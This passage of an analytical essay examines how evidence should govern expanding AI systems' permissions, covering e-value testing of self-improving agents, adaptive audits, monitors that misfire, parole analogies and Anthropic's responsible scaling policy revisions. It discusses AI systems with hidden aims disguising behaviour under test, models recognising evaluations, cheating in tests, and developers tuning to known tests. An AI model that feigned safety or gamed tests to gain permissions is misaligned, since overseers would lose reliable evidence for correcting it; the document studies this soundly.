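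An ordinary test with a fixed number of problems did almost as well in these experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring real evidence, not from using e-values. The experiments were small, with three to five runs for each model. PACE limits the error rate for each proposed change to 5 percent, so an agent that proposed 100 useless changes might still accept up to five. PACE also tests only whether the new version is better at the task, so a change that improved an agent's mathematics but weakened its safeguards would pass.

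*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) sets a limit for the agent's whole life. One of the paper's two agents analyses studies of whether a new drug product delivers its active ingredient to the body in the same way as an existing one. The dangerous error is approving a product that isn't equivalent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the agent's developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. Before deciding whether to deploy each new version, the researchers froze it and ran it on freshly simulated studies of products that were not equivalent. They deployed it only if they were confident that it wrongly approved no more than 4.52 percent of these products in every scenario.

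Each such check has a small chance of letting a bad version through, and over endless updates these chances would add up. Sun and colleagues make the chance allowed at each update proportional to 1 divided by the square of the update's number. It is about 0.24 percent for the first update, 0.06 percent for the second and 0.002 percent for the tenth. Including a small allowance for the starting version, the total never exceeds 0.5 percent, however many updates follow. They use exact confidence limits instead of e-values and finish all the simulations before deciding.

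| | Drug equivalence agent | Product launch agent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest error rate with no check on updates | 9.8% | 18.3% |
| Highest error rate with the check | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Share of the achievable detection power kept | 82% | 96% |

The second agent decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature. In one run, Claude proposed that this agent look at the sales data every day. This raised the agent's error rate to 17 percent, and the check rejected the update. Claude then designed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the final threshold to compensate, much as O'Brien and Fleming did in 1979.

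Sun and colleagues also tried deploying an update whenever they were confident that it made the agent better at detecting real effects. For the product launch agent, this produced error rates as high as 81.7 percent. An agent that approves almost everything misses very few good products, so it does well on a test of how many real effects it detects.

### Searching for failures

Testers of AI systems often choose each new case based on the last result, probing wherever the system looks weak. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to draw valid conclusions from this kind of search. The method places two bets at once, the first of which is against the hypothesis that the system has no failure mode, meaning no sizeable group of inputs on which its accuracy falls below a set level. The second is against the hypothesis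 that the auditor's search will eventually find a failure mode. Winning the first bet is evidence that the system has a failure mode, and winning the second means that the system has passed this particular audit.

In one test, they audited a system that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. An auditing program that learned during the audit found the weak categories without being directed to them. Across their experiments, the method sometimes needed only 20 observations to reach a conclusion.

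It can't pass a system that quickly, however. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance. In their simulations, auditors who sampled according to a fixed plan often passed systems that had a failure mode. The passes were technically correct, since those auditors weren't going to find the failure mode, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the system was sound.

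### Alarms that never stopped

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, and Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show what can happen when they fail. They used a betting method to monitor programs that continually correct forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. The monitor was supposed to raise an alarm when the pattern of forecast errors changed, and the program would then adapt faster. All 135 runs raised a false alarm at some point, whereas only about 7 should have if the assumptions had held.

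The method assumes that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. On artificial data with this property, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 run out of 60. But real forecast errors tend to resemble the ones just before them, and successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 time steps. The correction process added to the problem. When Han and Qu ran the complete program on artificial data with no change in it, all 60 runs raised alarms.

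The alarms also did damage during a disturbance in the weather data, when they repeatedly triggered the faster adaptation. At the worst moment, one model's error was 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who deploys such a monitor first run that exact version on data where nothing is wrong and report how often it raises an alarm.

The same mistake in a test for permission could produce a false pass, which is easier to miss than a false alarm. For example, if 500 clean sessions come from five customers who repeat the same task, an e-value computed as though the sessions were independent will rise far too quickly.

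### Making "unsafe" the hypothesis to reject

Every method here limits the chance of wrongly rejecting some hypothesis, so the choice of hypothesis determines which error is limited. In a drug trial, researchers have to reject the hypothesis that the drug doesn't work, and if they have too little data, the drug isn't approved. A search for failures often starts by presuming that the system works.

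| Study | Hypothesis that the evidence has to reject | What happens if there is too little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ZayxShawn | The change brings no improvement | The agent keeps its old version |
| Sun and colleagues | The new version's error rate is too high | The old version stays in use |
| Zhou and colleagues, first bet | The system has no failure mode | No failure is proved, which can look like a pass |
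| Zhou and colleagues, second bet | The auditor will find a failure | The system doesn't pass |

A developer deciding whether to expand a system's permissions should test the hypothesis that the system is unsafe and try to reject it, because the dangerous error is a false pass. Suppose "unsafe" means that the system does something seriously harmful in at least 1 in 100 tasks. If the system fails at exactly that rate, a developer that presumes safety and runs 100 tasks will see no failures 37 percent of the time. To reject "unsafe" with a 5 percent error rate, the developer would need 299 tasks in a row without a failure.

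An e-value lets the developer check results during testing and still pass a system after an occasional failure. The developer could bet as though the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000. Each clean task then multiplies the e-value by about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. The system passes after 332 clean tasks if it has no failures, and each failure adds about 254 clean tasks to that requirement. An unsafe system has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing, however long the developer continues. A system whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 has a 72 percent chance of passing without a failure. The 5 percent limit covers one system under one continuous test, so resetting the e-value to 1 after a bad run would bring back the problem of repeated testing.

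Very rare faults are as hard to rule out by counting clean runs as they are to find in a small trial with users. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million would take about three million clean tasks. A developer will therefore rarely be able to use clean runs to reject the hypothesis that a system is unsafe when the possible failures are catastrophic, and will need other evidence, such as an understanding of why the failure can't occur.

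More clean runs also don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial studied drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which would seem to help patients with heart disease. Its monitoring board stopped the trial because the drugs were harmful, when fewer than 10 percent of the expected events had occurred. A trial that counted only irregular heartbeats could have led to the drugs' approval even with perfect stopping boundaries. Likewise, Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers only the situations they simulate, and only if the agent can't tell a simulated study from a real one. A developer might reject the hypothesis that an agent is unsafe after thousands of ten-minute coding tasks and still know very little about what it will do when it works unsupervised for a week.

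## When the candidate or its developer knows the rule

Stopping boundaries limit false passes only if the candidate behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In a cancer trial, the rule for ending the trial doesn't affect whether a tumour shrinks or grows. But a prisoner who knows what the parole board looks for can act to meet those criteria, and an AI system or the company that built it might do the same.

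### A system with hidden aims

Suppose an AI system has aims its developer didn't intend, and would act on them if it had more freedom. Under a calendar schedule, it only has to wait. Under a conditional schedule, it has to pass the stated test, and its behaviour elsewhere doesn't count. Under case-by-case decisions, it has to persuade a person who may look at anything, so it has to behave well wherever that person might look.

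A calendar schedule expands a system's permissions on a set date regardless of its behaviour, which removes the reward for feigning good behaviour. The system's behaviour before that date may then be better evidence of its real aims, but its permissions expand even if that evidence is bad. If the developer can cancel the expansion after bad behaviour, the system again has a reason to pretend.

Suppose 10 of every 100 systems have hidden aims. A test passes all 90 harmless systems. It catches nine of the other ten if they behave naturally, but only two if they disguise their behaviour.

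| Rule | Systems with hidden aims that get the permission | Their share of all systems that get it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar schedule | 10 | 10% |
| Test, no disguise | 1 | 1.1% |
| Test, with disguise | 8 | 8.2% |

Even a test that systems can fool screens out more systems with hidden aims than a fixed schedule does. But if the developer doesn't realize that systems are fooling the test, it would believe that about 1 in 90 permitted systems had hidden aims, when the true figure was 1 in 12, and might reduce supervision. A developer that follows a fixed schedule knows that it hasn't screened out any such systems.

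### Parole in Georgia

A parole board decides case by case when to release a prisoner early, while a fixed sentence works like a fixed schedule. *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (Kuziemko, 2013) compares the two using a policy change in the US state of Georgia.

In 1997 Georgia announced that people convicted of certain crimes after 31 December would have to serve at least 90 percent of their sentence. Most of those affected had committed robbery or assault. The parole board kept its full powers over other prisoners, and Kuziemko used them as a comparison group, subtracting the change in their outcomes after the reform from the change for the affected prisoners. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

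The reform added only about two months to the average time served, relative to the comparison group, because most of these prisoners had already been serving nearly 90 percent of their sentences. It mainly took away the hope of getting out much earlier, as some had before the reform. A quarter had served about three-quarters of their sentence or less, and a tenth had served half or less.

| Outcome | Average across both groups | Change after losing early parole |
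|---|---|---|
| Return to prison within three years of release | 21.9% | +6.5 percentage points |
| Disciplinary infractions per year | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| Rehabilitation programmes completed per year | 0.58 | −0.13 |

The reoffending result is the firmest, ranging from 5.3 to 7.1 points depending on the statistical controls. If anything, the extra time served should have reduced reoffending, since Kuziemko estimates that each additional month in prison lowers the chance of return by 1.3 points. The infractions figure excludes the 2 percent of prisoners with the highest rates. When they are included, the effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Kuziemko treats the programme figures as more tentative because prisons were changing how they reported them.

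According to GCN (2024), a later study of a similar sentencing law found that the rate of return to prison within three years rose by 4.8 percentage points, or 23 percent.

Discretion seems to have done better in Georgia for two reasons. First, the parole board could tell, to some extent, who was likely to reoffend. In 1981 a mass release freed hundreds of prisoners before the dates the board had recommended. Among those who had served the same amount of time, prisoners with longer recommended terms were more likely to return to prison. A single fixed date would have kept low-risk prisoners too long and released high-risk ones too early. Second, prisoners who expected the board to reward lower risk had a reason to reduce their own.

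However, Kuziemko cautions that the study doesn't settle the general argument between rules and discretion. A rule can also reward effort, for instance by taking a month off a sentence for completing a drug treatment course. Georgia had no such rule, so although the study shows that judgment outperformed a calendar schedule, it can't compare either with a conditional schedule.

### Reforming and acting the part

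Some of these results could occur even if no prisoner reformed. A prisoner who plans to go back to robbery has as much reason as anyone else to avoid fights and sign up for courses before a parole hearing. But Kuziemko measured reoffending after release, when the board had no early release left to offer. If prisoners had only been acting, abolishing early parole would have made them behave worse in prison but left reoffending roughly unchanged. At least some must have changed, perhaps in ways that prison records don't capture, such as getting back in touch with their families.

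For a person, pretending to reform and reforming can be hard to separate. Someone who stays off drugs for two years to impress a parole board has still been off drugs for two years. The same may not be true of an AI system, because a year of good behaviour in tests might leave its hidden aims unchanged. Training a system until it passes could change its aims or only teach it when to hide them, and the test score would be the same in both cases.

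The board's ability to identify risky prisoners depended less on the prisoners' sincerity. Georgia's guidelines gave each prisoner between 1 and 20 points for characteristics such as age and criminal record, which were fixed on arrival, so a prisoner could not change the score by putting on an act. The board could depart from the resulting recommendation, though for less serious crimes it usually stayed within four months of it. The closest equivalents for an AI system would be facts such as how its developer trained it and how much damage it could do with the new permission.

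The incentive effect probably carries over better to developers than to their systems. A company can do real safety work if its next permission step depends on it. If a calendar schedule grants the step anyway, the company has less reason to do that work, just as Georgia prisoners had less reason to rehabilitate themselves after the reform.

### Models that recognise a test

Disguise would require a system to tell when someone is testing it, and current models often can. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that all 12 models they studied could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use better than chance. Given one of each, the models weakest at this task would identify the test about 76 percent of the time, and the strongest would do so 89 percent of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each better at this than the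 same company's older models in the study. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it covers internally represent the difference between tests and ordinary use.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. The newer model, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent of tests, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5. A developer that relied on unprompted remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

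Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in it. *A Model Organism* summarises other research in which models that voiced awareness of a test often behaved more safely, though the size and direction of the effect differ between models. If a model is safer when it recognises a test, its results will overstate its safety in use. The UK institute, AISI, has also caught models trying to cheat in its tests. This evidence doesn't establish that a current model is feigning good behaviour to gain more permissions, but it weakens the case for any conditional schedule that relies on observed behaviour alone. The problem also seems to be growing as models improve.

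### When the applicant runs the experiments

A developer usually pays for most of its own testing and can stop whenever it likes, as a drug company can, and this affects the standard a regulator should set. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a regulator that sees every result but doesn't pay for the tests, so it tends to want more evidence before approving. The company foresees this and stops testing sooner when early results disappoint, so the regulator sees less evidence and misses some good products.

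If the regulator can commit to a fixed standard beforehand, it should choose a more lenient one than it would otherwise apply, which benefits both the regulator and the company. Once the company has paid for its trials, the regulator is tempted to be stricter than it promised, the opposite of the central bank's temptation in the inflation game.

McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, allows the standard to change with the results. Suppose the harm from approving a bad product is four times the benefit from approving a good one. The regulator then breaks even on average if it approves a product when it is 80 percent sure the product is good, but it starts by requiring 95 percent. The regulator and the company both begin at 50 percent, but the first results are poor and their confidence drops to 30 percent. The company is about to quit. If the regulator now requires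 only 90 percent, the company needs about a fifth less further evidence (measured in log odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up) and may carry on. The regulator benefits, because it gains on average from an approval at 90 percent and gains nothing if the company quits.

McClellan proves that under the best rule, the standard stays fixed until the company is about to quit, then falls just enough to keep the company testing, and never rises again. If the evidence falls to a set minimum, the regulator rejects the product. Products approved after long, difficult testing are therefore more often bad. In the example, 1 in 10 of those approved at the lower standard would be bad, compared with 1 in 20 at the original standard.

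The best rule can change if the company knows something about its product that the regulator doesn't. The regulator may then offer a fast track with a low standard to a company that says it is confident. If the results fall to a set level, the company leaves the fast track and faces a higher standard. This makes the fast track less attractive to a company that has exaggerated its confidence, because it expects poor results.

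McClellan finds that a regulator unable to make binding promises can still reach the same outcome as one that can, provided there is no private information. When there is private information, the regulator needs to commit, because moving a company off the fast track hurts the regulator as well as the company. The best rule may also require the regulator to approve some less promising products that, given the evidence, it would rather reject.

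McClellan's results assume that the regulator sees all the evidence, that no money changes hands, and that a product is simply good or bad. They also assume that a company that quits gets nothing and its product reaches nobody. That last assumption fits AI poorly, because a developer that gives up on public release can still use the model internally. Lowering the standard also has a limit, however discouraged the developer is. If approving a bad product does 99 times as much harm as approving a good one does good, the regulator needs to be at least 99 percent sure the product is good.

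A regulator that can pay doesn't need to lower the standard. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a regulator that fixes the evidence threshold and promises to refund part of the company's testing costs if the product is approved. The company then decides how large each trial should be and when to quit. The regulator tracks the evidence with an e-value, the gambler's winnings described earlier, and approves the product when it reaches 20. This limits false approvals to 5 percent however the company plans its trials. If half of patients recover with the existing treatment, each recovery in the trial multiplies the e-value by 1.46 and each failure multiplies it by 0.54. If 65 percent of patients recover with the new drug, the e-value would reach 20 after roughly 100 patients.

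The paper also proves that an efficient search can find the best subsidy. For a given testing plan, a larger subsidy only costs the regulator more, so the best one is always just large enough to make the company switch to a better plan. In a simulation of antibiotic development, each trial had a fixed cost of $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and approval was worth $240 million to the company and $2 billion to society. The best subsidy was a 10.8 percent refund, which made the company about 22 percent less likely to quit and raised the benefit to society by 5.5 percent. Allowing up to four smaller trials had a larger effect. Across a range of values for the social benefit, it raised the total benefit by over 35 percent compared with a single large trial with its own best subsidy.

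These gains depend on how much social value the regulator assigns to approval. The calculation counts no loss when a bad product is approved, so only the 5 percent limit protects against that. For AI permissions, where the loss could be much larger than the benefit, a regulator would need a stricter threshold. Artola Velasco and colleagues also assume that neither side knows how good the product is and that every trial result is reported truthfully, so their analysis doesn't cover a developer that knows about a fault and designs its tests to miss it.

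### Tuning, timing and splitting

A developer that knows the exact test can prepare for that test alone. Suppose a model may go on wider release if it refuses at least 95 percent of 500 published dangerous requests. Training the model on those 500 requests may be the easiest way to pass, but the model might still answer a dangerous request that isn't on the list. The developer may not intend to cheat, but its engineers tend to work on whatever the company measures, and their bonuses may depend on the score.

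A developer can also influence the decision by choosing when to test. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* shows in a model that a drug company can keep a product on the market by delaying tests and spreading them out over time. The company can benefit from not knowing the results, because it has nothing bad to disclose until it runs the trial. An AI developer whose agent already works unsupervised would have the same reason to delay a test that might lead to the agent losing its permission. If the schedule withdraws permission only after a failed test, the developer can preserve it by postponing the test. A rule under which permission expires unless the agent has recently passed a test removes this advantage.

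A developer can avoid a test by splitting one large advance into several small ones. Suppose a rule requires a full review whenever a new model scores at least 20 percent higher than the previous release on some measure of capability. A developer could release five models in a row, each scoring 15 percent higher than the last. Capability would roughly double (1.15⁵ ≈ 2) without a review. If the rule instead compared each model with the last one that had a full review, the second release would trigger a review because it would score 32 percent higher than that model.

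The same problem arises when a rule allows a fixed risk at each step. Ten steps that each carry a 1 percent chance of serious harm together carry a chance of almost 10 percent, and twenty steps carry an 18 percent chance. Sun and colleagues avoided this by reducing the allowed risk with each update.

Developers can also exploit calendar schedules and case-by-case decisions. A schedule that grants a permission on 1 September gives a developer a reason to have its strongest model ready by then, tested or not. When a reviewer decides case by case, the developer chooses which results to present and when to ask. A reviewer who can demand further tests is harder to mislead this way, if they know which tests to ask for.

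### Secret and changing tests

Examiners can counter tuning by keeping the test secret or changing it often, since a developer can't train a model on questions it doesn't know. Even drawing questions at random from a public list helps. If a developer has prepared its model for 950 of the 1,000 scenarios on the list and the examiner draws 50, there is only about a 7 percent chance that the model was prepared for all 50.

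Keeping the test questions secret is less effective against a system that recognises tests in general, because it only needs to know that it is being tested. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, since a developer learns something from each result, especially if it can retake the test.

The greater drawback of secrecy is unpredictability. A developer can't easily plan two years of safety work towards a standard it hasn't seen, and its investors can't judge whether it is likely to pass. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a company that expects the regulator to keep asking for more gives up testing sooner. A standard that changes without notice could have the same effect. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the examiner has lowered the standard for a favoured company or raised it for an unpopular one.

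An examiner can avoid part of this problem by publishing the standard and hiding only the questions, as schools do with exams. The developer then knows that its model must refuse at least 95 percent of a certain kind of dangerous request, but not which requests the examiner will use. An outside auditor could keep a sealed copy of each test and check later that it was as hard as the last. This arrangement preserves most of the incentive to do real safety work. But the examiner has to keep writing new, equally difficult questions and describe the standard broadly enough that a model can't meet it just by being good at tests.

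## Whether AI developers' commitments bind: responsible scaling policies

The leading AI developers mostly write the standards for their own models, and they can rewrite them. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its policy's central promise, which was to hold models back if the safeguards weren't ready.

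### The if-then commitment

Responsible scaling policies began as sets of if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it with a weapons example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

A model has what Karnofsky calls a tripwire capability if its advice would give someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant experience, a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10 percent) of building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably withholds such advice from a determined user, and must store its weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release or even keep the model.

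People who disagree about whether or when an AI system will develop a dangerous capability can still agree to require safeguards once it does. Those who expect the capability next year also expect the safeguards by then, while those who think it will never arrive expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

But the tripwire is hard to test for. The most direct experiment would be to have novices make and release a weapon, which nobody can run. Volunteers could attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, so in 2024 most developers relied on quick tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A low score suggests that the model is far from the tripwire, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through the work. Karnofsky therefore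 suggested a buffer, with the safeguards required once the capability seems near.

He didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities", and hoped that regulators would eventually enforce commitments that had proved practical.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined but promised to work out the tests for each by the time it had built models at the level below. It also said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for their level, according to the wording quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible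 Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

After a year, Anthropic reported a few shortfalls, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Version 2.0 of its policy, dated 15 October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but gave the company more freedom in judging whether a model needed them. Anthropic would now make a reasoned case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, instead of relying on tests named in advance. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would now lead to further investigation, but no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically.

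Anthropic made two more revisions shortly before it first applied ASL-3. One of them, version 2.1 of 31 March 2025, added a weapons threshold and split the threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped the promise to prepare the next level's tests in advance, because capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

Version 2.2, of 14 May, changed a footnote to narrow the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. Previously the company had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing the weights alone, and all insiders compromised by a state. Later that month the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

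Anthropic had a sensible reason for narrowing the requirement. The weapons risk behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. But the company made the change only days before it had to comply, and outsiders couldn't know whether it would have made the same correction if the original standard had been easy to meet.

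### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The company now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic pauses or delays | No general promise to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, with stricter levels to follow | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever rivals do |
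| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own requirement at higher levels | Recommendation for the industry |
| Models that can automate AI research | Anthropic makes a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety |

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public goals that the company calls "not hard commitments", and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met them. The company promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it.

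Every three to six months, Anthropic must produce a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its public models and some internal ones, and explains why the benefits justify that danger. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about models with unintended aims on eight claims, among them that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". It also gives four reasons the case could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

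Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving it, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

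Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it restricted the full Risk Report to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it, but they now receive a version with minimal redactions.

Two of the revisions changed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the pace of AI progress itself to double, not just researchers' productivity. If better methods and more computing power normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, they would have to multiply it by about 81 to meet the threshold. The threshold also isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow enough to keep the overall pace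 steady. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic credits the old policy with some successes. The company built better filters against weapons requests because it needed to meet ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models pass most quick biology tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is also weak evidence that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

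Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND concludes that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

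Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. In *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), he accepts that the old policy gave the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", the image economists use for a central bank's firm promise. He also argues that the company had always been able to revise the policy. In his view, rigid commitments can take a lot of work and add little safety, and a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

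He also thinks the old promise distorted the company's assessment of risk. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping for years, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Dropping the required stop should make it easier to report danger honestly, but it also means that such a report no longer triggers an automatic response.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and less careful. If Anthropic had a long lead, a pause would reduce the risk without letting a competitor overtake it. Version 3.0 allows for this by promising delay when the company has clear evidence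 that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Such evidence will rarely exist, because companies can keep their strongest models private.

### The case that it spent trust

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI write that they disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They argue that Anthropic could have kept more commitments of its own, such as requiring board approval for releases above a certain capability or setting a minimum budget for its safety goals.

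Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If they were right, leaving the promise to pause in place would have meant using a loophole later, and the company would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company won't keep. They also value the new reports on internal models and point out that Anthropic hasn't lowered any safeguard already in place.

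Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit the change before it had to act on it, but he objects that people had relied on the promise. In an earlier argument online, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had told a critic that the policy's conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic of using its commitments to recruit people worried about safety, Drake Thomas, an employee, agreed that these had played some role. Thomas also said that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, which "reflected pretty poor judgement".

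Mowshowitz thinks the prospect of public anger enforced the old commitments. Karnofsky treats the angry reaction as evidence that hard commitments cause trouble, whereas Mowshowitz thinks it was enforcement working as it should. Mowshowitz now regards everything in the policy as a statement of intent, and expects other developers to be less willing to make sacrifices for safety. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still praised the company for taking bold stands, and called its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate.

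### The research threshold is met

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had worked with Karnofsky on the original idea, published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the company's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for AI research.

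Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-driven progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

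The 2025 policy would have required much stronger security or a halt at a very similar threshold. Under version 3.4, the company's own plan at this point is mainly security research, closer monitoring of its AI development, more safety testing, and a Risk Report with outside review.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company had voluntarily paused one kind of permission step. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A few days into the pause, it was too early to know whether it would meet those conditions. The pause is evidence against the view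 that a company will never hold back without a binding promise. But Anthropic can resume releases at any time, and the research threshold concerns what models do inside the company, which a halt to general release doesn't restrict.

### Temptation, learning or a planned exit?

The February rewrite looks partly like time inconsistency. Recruits and supporters acted on the promise early, and keeping it later would have burdened the company much more than making it had. Thomas said that staff had discussed a policy like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, so this wasn't a last-minute retreat to launch a finished model. That is only modest evidence against a temptation to break the promise, though, since a company that sees a burdensome obligation coming has good reason to remove it early.

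Nobody knew in 2023 how long biology test results would stay ambiguous. Anthropic's experience since then justifies changing the tests or adding a wider buffer. It doesn't by itself justify dropping the pause, because a developer can treat an ambiguous result as though the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3. The argument about competitors wasn't new. Karnofsky had already warned in a 2024 primer that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and he suggested an escape clause for that case.

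Anthropic's policy had contained such a clause from the start, but the company didn't use it in February. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation in which others moved ahead without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen". Instead it amended the policy under a general power that didn't have this condition. What the company learned therefore explains its new approach to testing fairly well, but it seems to have dropped the promise to pause more because of competitive pressure that it could largely have foreseen.

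### How an escape clause can strengthen a promise

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann published a theory of commitments that hold in ordinary times and give way in extreme ones. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, as Rogoff had proposed, but can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary years an override isn't worth the penalty, so the banker decides freely. In a severe crisis it would be, and the threat alone makes the banker yield to the government just enough to avoid an override.

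In a simpler version, which fits the inflation game described earlier, the bank can break its own promise but takes a loss for doing so. Suppose the benefit of surprise inflation is 1 in ordinary years, which are nine out of ten, and 10 in extreme years. If the bank has promised zero inflation, it gains 0.5 by breaking the promise in an ordinary year and 50 in an extreme one. If the loss from a breach is 5, the bank keeps its promise in ordinary years and breaks it in extreme ones.

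| Arrangement | Average loss if 1 year in 10 is extreme | Average loss if every other year is extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Unbreakable promise of zero | 0 | 0 |
| Free choice each year | −1.8 | 5 |
| Promise of zero that costs 5 to break | −2.6 | 5 |

The breakable promise is the best of the three when extreme years are rare. When they are common, the public expects the bank to break its promise half the time, and the promise works no better than free choice. If the penalty for breaking the promise were below 0.5, the bank would break it every year, and if the penalty were above 50, the bank would never break it.

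### Clauses about competitors

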